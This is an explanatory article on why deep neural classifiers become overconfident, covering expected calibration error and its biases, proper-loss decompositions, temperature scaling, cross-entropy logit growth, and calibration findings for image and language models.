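# Why deep classifiers are overconfident, and what calibration losses cost in accuracy

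## What does it mean for a classifier to be overconfident?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Deep classifiers do this with neural networks, which are many-layered functions whose parameters an optimiser adjusts to fit a set of labelled examples. Nearly all of them return a probability for each class along with the predicted class, and people often rely on the probability as much as on the prediction. A hospital might, for instance, let software handle the scans it classifies with high probability and pass the rest to a doctor. This only works if predictions given a probability of 95% are right about 95% of the time. A classifier is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than its accuracy, for example when it gives each prediction in a batch a probability of 95% but gets only 85% of them right.

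The harm from such a gap is easiest to see in decision rules. Suppose a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed case. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that the rule with the least expected harm is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 80%. If the cases that the classifier puts at 80% are real only 65% of the time, the same rule produces too many false alarms, and examining the rule alone would not reveal why.

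### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its probability, here 84%, is the confidence.

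Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Scaling up all the logits widens those differences, which can make a network more confident without making it more accurate. For example, doubling the three logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 98% but doesn't change the predicted class.

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. With the logits above, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is the true one and 3.17 if the third is. The loss grows without bound as the probability of the true class approaches zero. On test data, the same quantity is called negative log-likelihood, or NLL.

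### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that drew wide attention to overconfidence in deep networks, define it like this. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

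P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. This definition applies to groups of predictions, so one wrong prediction at 80% confidence doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain.

Weather forecasting is where the idea comes from. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands and sets each band against what happened. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, rain followed 8, or 53%, so the forecaster had been a little too cautious there. Plotting such a table gives a reliability diagram, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Overconfident predictions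 fall below it, since their accuracy is lower than their confidence, and underconfident ones lie above. (The labels are easy to swap: a later survey, Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, has them the wrong way round.)

With more than two classes, calibration can mean several things, which Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish. Confidence calibration, defined above, concerns only the probability of the predicted class. Classwise calibration concerns the probability of each class separately, so among all inputs given a 10% chance of being a truck, 10% should be trucks. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the class frequencies among the inputs that received that list, and it implies both weaker versions. Work on deep classifiers mostly measures confidence calibration, which is enough for deciding when to trust a prediction but not for a doctor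 who also cares about the second and third most likely diagnoses.

### Expected calibration error

No finite test set can check the definition directly. Confidence is a continuous number, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The standard way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

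ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, and most later papers have done the same.

Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
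|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 6 percentage points, all of it from the confident predictions, which a user would be least likely to double-check. Because the formula uses absolute values, an underconfident classifier could also have an ECE of 6 points. Comparing the overall averages gives the direction of the error. Mean confidence here is 81% and accuracy is 75%, so the classifier is overconfident.

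### Proper losses, and the two parts of a loss

Classifiers are ordinarily trained to minimize cross-entropy, not ECE. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, which means its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. If an event happens with probability q and the prediction is p, the expected cross-entropy is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p), which has its only minimum at p = q, where its derivative with respect to p is zero.

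The Brier score is strictly proper too. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

Not every reasonable-looking loss is strictly proper. If the absolute distance |y − p| replaces the squared distance, the best prediction for an event with q = 85% is 100%, so the loss rewards overconfidence. Classification error, the share of wrong answers, is proper but not strictly proper. With two classes and q = 85%, every prediction above 50% picks the same class, so predicting 99.9% gives the same error rate as correctly predicting 85%.

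Any expected proper loss splits into two parts, and much of the debate about calibration turns on this split. Let C stand for the actual class frequencies among all inputs that received the same prediction. Then, in the notation of Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*,

expected loss = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

where f(X) is the prediction for input X. The term with d is the calibration error, the distance from the predictions to the frequencies behind them. The term with e is the refinement error, the uncertainty left over once the predictions have been replaced by those frequencies. For cross-entropy, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and e is the Shannon entropy. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance and e is Σ q(1−q), summed over the classes.

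When confidence is scored as a forecast of whether each of the 100 predictions is right, the mean squared error is 0.1785, of which calibration accounts for 0.0060 and refinement for 0.1725. Cross-entropy is 0.565, with 0.042 from calibration and 0.523 from refinement. Miscalibration that gives an ECE of 6 points therefore contributes only about 3% of the squared error and 7% of the cross-entropy. The rest arises because the classifier's confidence partly, but not fully, separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

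Berta and colleagues also prove that the calibration error is the amount by which the loss falls when the classifier's output is passed through the best possible correcting function. This function sees only the predicted probabilities, not the input. The refinement error is the loss that remains. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) states that, for two classes, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction can lower its expected strictly proper loss.

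*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits refinement error into the uncertainty that no classifier could remove, given the input features, and the error from information the classifier loses when it compresses those features into a few probabilities. In a small example from Silva Filho and colleagues, with ten cases in three classes, a classifier has a Brier score of 0.71, made up of 0.19 calibration error and 0.52 refinement error. A perfect model of the same data would still score 0.45. The other 0.07 of refinement error arises because the classifier gives identical probabilities to six cases that the features could have divided into two kinds. Adjusting the classifier's output can't remove this error, because any correcting function would give all six cases the same result.

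Minimising a proper loss makes a classifier calibrated when the minimisation ranges over every possible predictor, because the true probabilities are then the best choice. Real training searches a restricted family, and the best predictor in that family can be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show that this can happen even with logistic regression, which fits a simple S-shaped curve using cross-entropy. In their example, one class is spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 on the left, one half in the overlap and 1 on the right. A smooth curve can't follow these steps, so the best-fitting one is badly miscalibrated. A predictor that always predicted 50% would be perfectly calibrated here but would have a higher loss.

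### Temperature scaling

Correcting a classifier's outputs can remove part of its loss. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, makes the correction with a single number, T. After training the network as usual, practitioners freeze it and find the T that minimises NLL on held-out labelled examples when every logit is divided by T. They then divide all logits by this T before applying softmax.

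A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, and T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting T takes a fraction of a second. Berta and colleagues point out that the NLL is convex in 1/T, so a bisection search finds the optimum.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature T can't change accuracy, because it preserves their order and so leaves the predicted class the same for every input. Refinement doesn't change either, because multiplying the scaled logits by T recovers the original probabilities, so no information about the input is lost. NLL is therefore a sensible loss for fitting T, since with refinement fixed, T can reduce only the calibration error.

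A single temperature can't correct every calibration error, though. If the 100 predictions above come from a two-class problem, the temperature that minimises NLL on them is about 1.67. It lowers the 95% confidence to 85.4%, which is almost exactly right, but it also lowers the already correct 60% confidence to 56%. ECE falls from 6 points to 1.8. The problem is worse in the ten-case example, where the classifier gives 60% to a class in six cases, but that class is right in only one of them and another class is right in three. A full correction would switch the predicted class in those six cases and get six of the ten right instead of four, but temperature scaling can't change the predicted class.

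Berta and colleagues prove that rescaling by a single number is enough to calibrate a linear model of two equally common classes whose features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The length of the model's weight vector determines its confidence and the direction determines its accuracy, and rescaling the vector to the right length brings the calibration error to zero. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, but the method works well in practice. In 2017 Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ECE fell from 16.5 points to 1.3. Rescaling remains the baseline that any training loss designed for calibration has to beat.

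### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 30 of the 40 predictions at 60% in the example were right instead of 24, the classifier would be 10 points overconfident in one group and 15 points underconfident in the other. With one bin for each group, the ECE would be 12 points. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero, because the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 81%.

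The same thing happens inside ordinary bins. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the calibration error but never overstate it. They construct cases where the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 49 percentage points. They also recalibrated an image classifier trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and measured the remaining error on 25,000 images with finer and finer bins. The measured error was about 2 points with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

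Small samples, by contrast, inflate the estimate. When a perfectly calibrated classifier makes forty predictions at 60% confidence, chance alone moves their accuracy about 6 points away from 60% on average, and the absolute value in the formula counts deviations in either direction as error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences. On test sets of 200 examples with 15 equal-width bins, the standard estimate, which they computed by averaging squared rather than absolute gaps, was systematically large even though the true error was zero. The bias also affects choices between methods. When they used the binned estimate to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten networks, the choice matched that of their more careful reference estimate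 only three times. With their own estimator, which gives every bin the same number of predictions and adds bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, the choice matched seven times.

Using more bins reveals calibration error that wider bins hide, but it also adds noise, and both effects raise the measured calibration error. A half-point difference between two methods on a small test set may be due only to the choice of bins.

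*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) makes two further criticisms of ECE. Deep networks are usually very confident, so the top one or two bins hold most of the predictions and determine most of the result. ECE also uses only the probability of the predicted class. On ImageNet, histogram binning, a recalibration method, cut ECE from 6.7 points to 1.5, but a version of the measure that treats each class separately fell only from 22.4 to 18.1.

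Several variants address these faults:

- Adaptive calibration error places the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions.
- Classwise ECE computes the gap for every class separately and averages over the classes.
- Smooth calibration error drops the bins and looks for the largest correlation between the prediction errors and any bounded, slowly varying function of the prediction.

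Unlike exact, unbinned calibration error, smooth calibration error changes little when predictions change little. Suppose a predictor gives every picture in an even mix of cats and dogs a 50% chance of being a dog. Its exact calibration error is zero. If its predictions shift to 50.001% for dogs and 49.999% for cats, the exact error rises to about 50 points, because every picture given 50.001% is a dog and every picture given 49.999% is a cat, while the smooth error barely changes.

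The newest estimators treat calibration error as the amount of loss that a correction to the classifier's probabilities can remove. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a flexible correction on one part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest, using a proper loss constructed to give the result in the same units as ECE. On average, the estimate is never higher than the true error, and it can be split into overconfidence and underconfidence. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. Most published comparisons between training losses, however, use the ordinary binned ECE.

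Even when estimated accurately, calibration error doesn't measure how well a classifier distinguishes the classes. A classifier that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, it assigns each a probability of 10%, is right 10% of the time, and has an ECE of zero. Its classwise and smooth ECE are also zero. Its cross-entropy is 2.30, all of it refinement error. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ECE together with a proper loss, which also penalizes failure to distinguish the classes.

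## Why does cross-entropy training produce overconfidence?

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, yet networks trained on it are often overconfident because training minimises the loss on a fixed set of examples rather than the expected loss on new ones. A large network can learn to classify every training example correctly. After that, training can reduce the loss further only by widening the gap between the true class's logit and the others, which raises confidence. Confidence also rises on new inputs, including those the network misclassifies.

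### Why the logits keep growing

Suppose a network with three classes gives every input the logits 2, 0 and 0 in some order, so that its confidence is always 78.7%. It gets all of its training examples right but only 80% of its test examples. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 96.5% and leaves every predicted class as it was:

| | Logits 2, 0, 0 | Logits 4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a correct prediction | 0.24 | 0.04 |
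| Loss on a wrong prediction | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Average training loss (100% accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Average test loss (80% accuracy) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Training ECE | 21.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Test ECE | 1.3 points | 16.5 points |

The model classifies every training example correctly, so doubling the logits can only lower the training loss. On the test set, it misclassifies one example in five, and the added loss on those examples outweighs the small reductions on the rest. Doubling the logits also moves confidence closer to the training accuracy and further from the test accuracy.

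A short calculation gives the point of balance. With logits s, 0 and 0 and accuracy a, the average loss is

L(s) = log(eˢ + 2) − a·s

The derivative of the loss with respect to s is eˢ/(eˢ + 2) − a, which is the confidence minus the accuracy. Increasing s therefore lowers the loss while confidence is below accuracy and raises it once confidence is above accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the best s is log 8, about 2.08, where the confidence is exactly 80%. At 100% accuracy, the confidence is always too low, so increasing s always lowers the loss and no finite s is best. Cross-entropy matches confidence to accuracy, as a proper loss should, but only to accuracy on the training set.

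Real networks give different logits to different inputs, but the direction of the effect is the same. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that confidence rises when the gap between the top logit and any other logit widens, and that a network can widen all these gaps at once by scaling up its last-layer weights.

The growth slows because, at 100% accuracy, the slope of the loss is one minus the confidence, which shrinks towards zero. If gradient descent acted directly on s with a fixed step size, each further unit of s would eventually take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

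Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study logistic regression with at least as many parameters as training examples, where some weight vector separates the two classes of training examples perfectly. As gradient descent runs, the weight vector grows without limit, and its direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The labels in their model are noisy, so the true probabilities are never 0% or 100%, but the predicted probabilities approach those extremes. They prove that the test cross-entropy goes to infinity and that the squared distance between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant.

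If training stops at the right moment, however, that distance goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The right moment depends on the true parameters, so this proves that a good stopping point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Test loss and test error during training

Guo and colleagues observed the effect in 2017 while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps, by a factor of ten. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. NLL then rose for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They call this overfitting to NLL without overfitting to the error rate. Across their experiments, they linked miscalibration to large networks and weak regularisation (little restraint on the weights), but did not claim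 to have shown a causal link.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked correct and wrong predictions separately, because an average over the whole test set doesn't show which predictions cause the rise. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150. Average test NLL and test ECE then both rose markedly. The whole rise in NLL came from misclassified test images, while NLL on correctly classified ones kept falling, as in the three-class example.

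Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. It fell during training for both right and wrong test predictions, so the network was becoming more confident even in its mistakes. They compared the network's last-layer weights with those of three others trained on focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that puts less weight on examples the network already classifies confidently. The cross-entropy network began with the smallest last-layer weights and ended with the largest, and the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as calibration was getting worse. Logit growth predicts this correlation, though the evidence comes from a single architecture.

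Stopping training before the test loss rises can improve calibration but lower accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on validation data, its test ECE improved but its test error was significantly higher. In Guo's run, the last two points of accuracy came while NLL was getting worse.

Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement error helps explain this. Berta and colleagues estimated both parts of the validation loss after every epoch by fitting a temperature and measuring how much the loss fell. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their minimums at different epochs, and neither was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest. Guo's curve can be read the same way, with calibration error growing faster than refinement error shrank as the network kept getting better at telling the classes apart. Early stopping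 on the total loss gives up some of that refinement to limit calibration error, most of which a temperature could remove afterwards.

Longer training doesn't always improve accuracy, though. In a broad class of the noisy problems that Wu and colleagues study, any weight vector that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, while gradient descent stopped at a well-chosen time needs only polynomially many.

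### How confidence spreads from training examples to new inputs

Large logits on the training examples do harm only if the network's confidence extends to other inputs. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, tested how far it extends. They trained five architectures to zero training error on subsets of 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then sampled random points around each training image at increasing distances, measured as a share of the distance to the nearest training image of another class.

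The probability of the original class stayed close to 100% out to roughly 20–30% of that distance, for every architecture and dataset. The same happened with random CIFAR-10 labels, which leave nothing to learn that could apply to a new image. A test image that falls inside such a neighbourhood but belongs to another class gets a wrong prediction with near-certain confidence. But random points around an image are mostly not photographs, so this experiment can't measure how often real test images fall there.

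Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, compare training and test data directly. They start from an inequality that holds for any classifier:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. In their experiments, training ECE was close to zero, even for networks that still made many errors on the training set. The calibration gap was never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. If both patterns hold, a network that does about as well on new data as on its training data must be well calibrated.

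The three-class example suggests that networks become overconfident because minimising cross-entropy pulls their confidence towards their training accuracy. A network that was just as confident on test data would be overconfident by the difference between its training and test accuracy. The overconfidence would be smaller if the network was somewhat less confident on test data.

Carrell and colleagues tracked this while training a small vision transformer, an attention-based image network, to tell cars from trucks. The pictures came from a collection of millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. With 10,000 training images, training and test ECE both stayed under 5 points for roughly the first thousand batches, while test error was still above 20%. The gap between training and test error then widened, and test ECE rose with it. By the end, training error and training ECE were approaching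 zero, and test ECE was close to the test error. This is the most overconfident a classifier can be, because one that is 100% confident in every prediction is overconfident by exactly its error rate.

Carrell and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on fresh images in every epoch, so it had no fixed set to memorise. Its test ECE stayed at or below about 5 points over a wide range of test errors. This is stronger evidence than the training curves, because the amount of data changes while the architecture and loss stay the same. It suggests that the overconfidence comes from reusing limited data, not from the network's size alone. But they present both regularities as observations with exceptions, and they trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), which normally narrows the gap between training and test error.

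### When a simple correction could lower the loss

A perfectly calibrated predictor is one whose expected loss no correction of its output can reduce. Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version, which matters more in practice because no real network is perfectly calibrated. They allow only simple corrections, in which the adjustment changes slowly as the prediction changes. The post-processing gap is the most that such a correction can reduce the expected loss. For two classes and the squared loss,

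ε² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2ε

where ε is the smooth calibration error. If ε is 0.1, for instance, the best simple correction lowers the squared loss by at least 0.01 and at most 0.2. A predictor is therefore nearly calibrated exactly when no simple correction would help much, even if its loss is far from the lowest possible.

The proof is short. Write f for the prediction, y for the outcome (0 or 1) and η for the adjustment. The squared loss after the correction is

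E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²]

The middle term contains the correlation between the prediction errors and the adjustment. This correlation is at most ε by definition, so the loss can't fall by more than 2ε. Conversely, suppose an adjustment η, never larger than 1 in absolute value, has a correlation of β with the errors. Adding β·η to the prediction lowers the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β², so choosing the adjustment with the largest correlation lowers it by at least ε². A similar result holds for cross-entropy if the adjustment acts on the logit and moves it by no more than 4 in either direction.

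Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that deep networks should pass this test on the loss they are trained to minimise. A few extra layers can represent any simple correction, so if a correction would noticeably lower the loss, the network should already have learned an equivalent one during training. Logistic regression has no such layers, which is why it can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

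However, this argument applies to the training loss, while calibration on new data depends on the expected loss. In the three-class example, halving the logits 4, 0 and 0 would lower the test loss by about 0.20 but raise the training loss by the same amount, so training moves away from this correction. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were badly calibrated. When a model sees a huge dataset about once, training loss and test loss are nearly the same, so training minimises both.

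A model is calibrated exactly when no correction to its predictions would be useful. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this equivalence to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They assume that pretraining with cross-entropy makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and predict that a language model will be calibrated wherever the necessary correction is easy to learn.

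*L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves bounds on smooth calibration error for both training and test data when training penalises the squared length of the weights. The bound on the training set depends on the strength of the penalty and how close the optimiser gets to the minimum. A second bound limits how much the error can differ on new data, depending on how flexible the family of models is. The two bounds correspond to the two terms in Carrell's inequality.

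### Margins on training and test data

The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, use it to explain why training ECE vanishes. Let Q be the average of exp(−margin) over a set of examples. An example with a margin of 4 contributes 0.02 to this average, and one with a margin of −4 contributes 55. If there are K classes and every training example has a positive margin, then

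Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)·Q

Doubling the logits in the three-class example lowers Q on the training set from 0.135 to 0.018. The lower bound on the training ECE falls from 4.5 to 0.6 points, and the upper bound falls from 27.1 to 3.7. The actual ECE falls from 21.3 to 3.5 points, near the upper bound in both cases. The training ECE must therefore shrink exponentially as the training margins grow.

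For test data, Morosini and colleagues prove only the upper bound, which gives little information about overconfidence. Every wrong prediction contributes more than 1 to Q, so (K − 1)·Q is always larger than the error rate, and overconfidence can't exceed the error rate anyway. They also use the smallest margin in a small region around each input, which makes the bound even looser. Their distinction between right and wrong predictions is more useful. Larger logits increase the margins of correct predictions but make the negative margins of wrong predictions more negative. Cross-entropy corrects negative margins on training examples but not on test examples.

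Their experiments support part of this account. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using several optimisers. Training ECE began low, rose, and fell again as the network fitted its data, whereas Carrell and colleagues found that it stayed near zero throughout. One optimiser, Muon, which evens out the sizes of the gradient's components, produced unusually large training margins. With Muon, training ECE dropped almost to zero while test ECE stayed high.

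In their second experiment, however, which trained a 20-layer network with ordinary cross-entropy, Muon was not an outlier. Its test ECE was 6.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the widely used optimiser AdamW and 8.1 for plain stochastic gradient descent. Large training margins alone evidently don't determine how overconfident a network is on new data. Morosini and colleagues propose a training objective that also keeps margins large near each training example.

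### Overconfidence without memorisation

A model can be overconfident even when it has too few parameters to memorise its training set. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove this for logistic regression in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. They assume favourable conditions, in which the labels come from a logistic model with weight vector w*, the inputs are d independent normally distributed numbers, and there are many more training examples, n, than parameters, d. They fit the weights by minimising cross-entropy without regularisation. In the limit where n and d both grow and their ratio stays fixed, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. When d/n is small, confidence exceeds accuracy at confidence level p by approximately Cₚ·d/n, where Cₚ is positive and depends on p.

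The cause is that the fitted weight vector ŵ is slightly wrong in both length and direction. If θ is the angle between ŵ and w*, the excess confidence at level p is

p − E[σ(A·σ⁻¹(p) + B·Z)]

where σ is the logistic function, σ⁻¹(p) is the logit for probability p, and Z is a standard normal variable. A equals cos θ times the length of w* divided by the length of ŵ, and B equals sin θ times the length of w*. A is below 1 for small d/n, so the true logit is on average smaller than the fitted one. The part of the true logit that the fitted direction misses acts as random noise, and this lowers the average probability further because the logistic curve flattens out above 50%.

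For a true weight vector of length 1, as in the simulations, the formula gives about 1.5 percentage points of overconfidence at the 80% level with 100 examples per parameter, and roughly 6 or 7 points with 20.

In classical statistics, the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of examples grows. The calibration error is then about as likely to be positive as negative, so classical theory doesn't predict a systematic bias. Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted models were overconfident throughout, and the results closely matched the group's own theory.

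They also fitted a linear classifier to the raw pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in five classes, which are far from normally distributed. The classifier was overconfident both on the real labels and on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. Overconfidence isn't mathematically inevitable, though. They built an underconfident model by replacing the logistic function with a specially shaped curve, but it was underconfident only for predictions between about 50% and 51%.

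This result and the memorisation account describe weak and strong forms of the same effect. Any model fitted to a finite sample partly fits that sample's random quirks, so it does better on its training examples than on new ones. Minimising cross-entropy makes the logits the right size for the training examples, which is too large for new data. The mismatch is small, of order d/n, when there are many examples per parameter, and it grows as examples become scarcer. Once the model can separate the training examples perfectly, no finite size is best, and the logits grow for as long as training continues. In terms of Błasiok's theorem, rescaling the logits of the fitted logistic regression can't lower its training loss, but shrinking them would lower its loss on new data.

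None of these proofs covers a deep network that learns its own features. The random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, is a step in that direction. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses how this model's calibration changes as the number of features grows. With well-chosen regularisation, calibration follows a curve like double descent, in which a model's test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. The number of parameters is therefore not enough to predict overconfidence, even in a model this simple.

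## Which networks are overconfident today?

Language models fine-tuned as classifiers can be almost as overconfident as mathematically possible, but some large image models are well calibrated or even underconfident. These findings don't fit the earlier view that overconfidence results from size. That view came from comparing the small neural networks of the early 2000s, which were usually well calibrated, with the deep image networks of the 2010s, which were usually overconfident.

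### Depth, width and regularisation

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

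Many things had changed between those two networks, so Guo and colleagues varied four of them separately:

| What they varied | Network | Effect on ECE | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | Rose with more layers | Could improve |
| Width | 14-layer ResNet | Rose with more filters per layer | Could improve |
| Batch normalisation | 6-layer convolutional network | Rose when they added it | Improved slightly |
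| Weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | Fell with more decay | Best at a middle setting |

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable, worsened calibration at both high and low learning rates. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and ECE kept falling as the decay was increased well past the best setting for accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore tends to leave it too low for good calibration.

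Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Each experiment changed one setting, but that setting also affects how closely a network fits its training examples, and logits keep growing once the network fits them all. A deeper or wider network can fit them all more easily on a dataset as small as CIFAR-100, so the experiments can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having too little data for that size.

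### Newer image models

Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, published measurements of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Three of the newer families were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet:

- Vision transformers (ViT), which cut the image into patches and relate them through attention.
- MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but uses only simple fully connected layers.
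- BiT, a set of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets.

CLIP, which learns to match images with text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, was also well calibrated for its accuracy. Most models were still slightly overconfident, and more so on corrupted images. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, the only one trained with label smoothing, was clearly underconfident. Label smoothing moves a little of the probability in each training label from the true class to the others.

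Larger models within a family tended to have higher calibration error, as in 2017, but the increase was small compared with the gain in accuracy. In one pair of vision transformers, the bigger model cut the error rate from 19.4% to 11.8% while its ECE rose from 1.0 to 1.7 points. Minderer and colleagues then considered a user who could refer low-confidence cases to a person at a fixed cost. The bigger transformer had the lower total cost at every referral cost and referral rate they tried.

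Even the direction of the size effect is uncertain. Among the BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling rose with the error rate for some bin counts and fell for others, because noise within the bins inflates ECE more for less accurate models.

The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT network had an ECE of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.9 points respectively. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Neither model size nor pretraining explained the differences between model families, so Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture did. In particular, they suggested that networks without convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) had an advantage.

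The evidence for that suggestion is incomplete because BiT is a convolutional network, so the experiment doesn't show how well calibrated a vision transformer would be without its pretraining. In *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers from scratch on ImageNet, and the ranking reversed. A small transformer had an ECE of 9.7 points, against 3.4 for a ResNet-50. Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the conflict, although they also trained the two networks with different optimisers. Either way, a network without convolutions isn't necessarily well calibrated.

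### Models that are too cautious

More recent image models can be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, all pretrained on the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, alongside three older designs. All three newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4 points against 3.8).

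Temperature scaling removed most of this error, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the older transformer's to 2.1, so the newer model ended up better on both measures. ConvNeXt's initial ECE was high mostly because its logits were too small overall, which dividing them all by a single number can correct.

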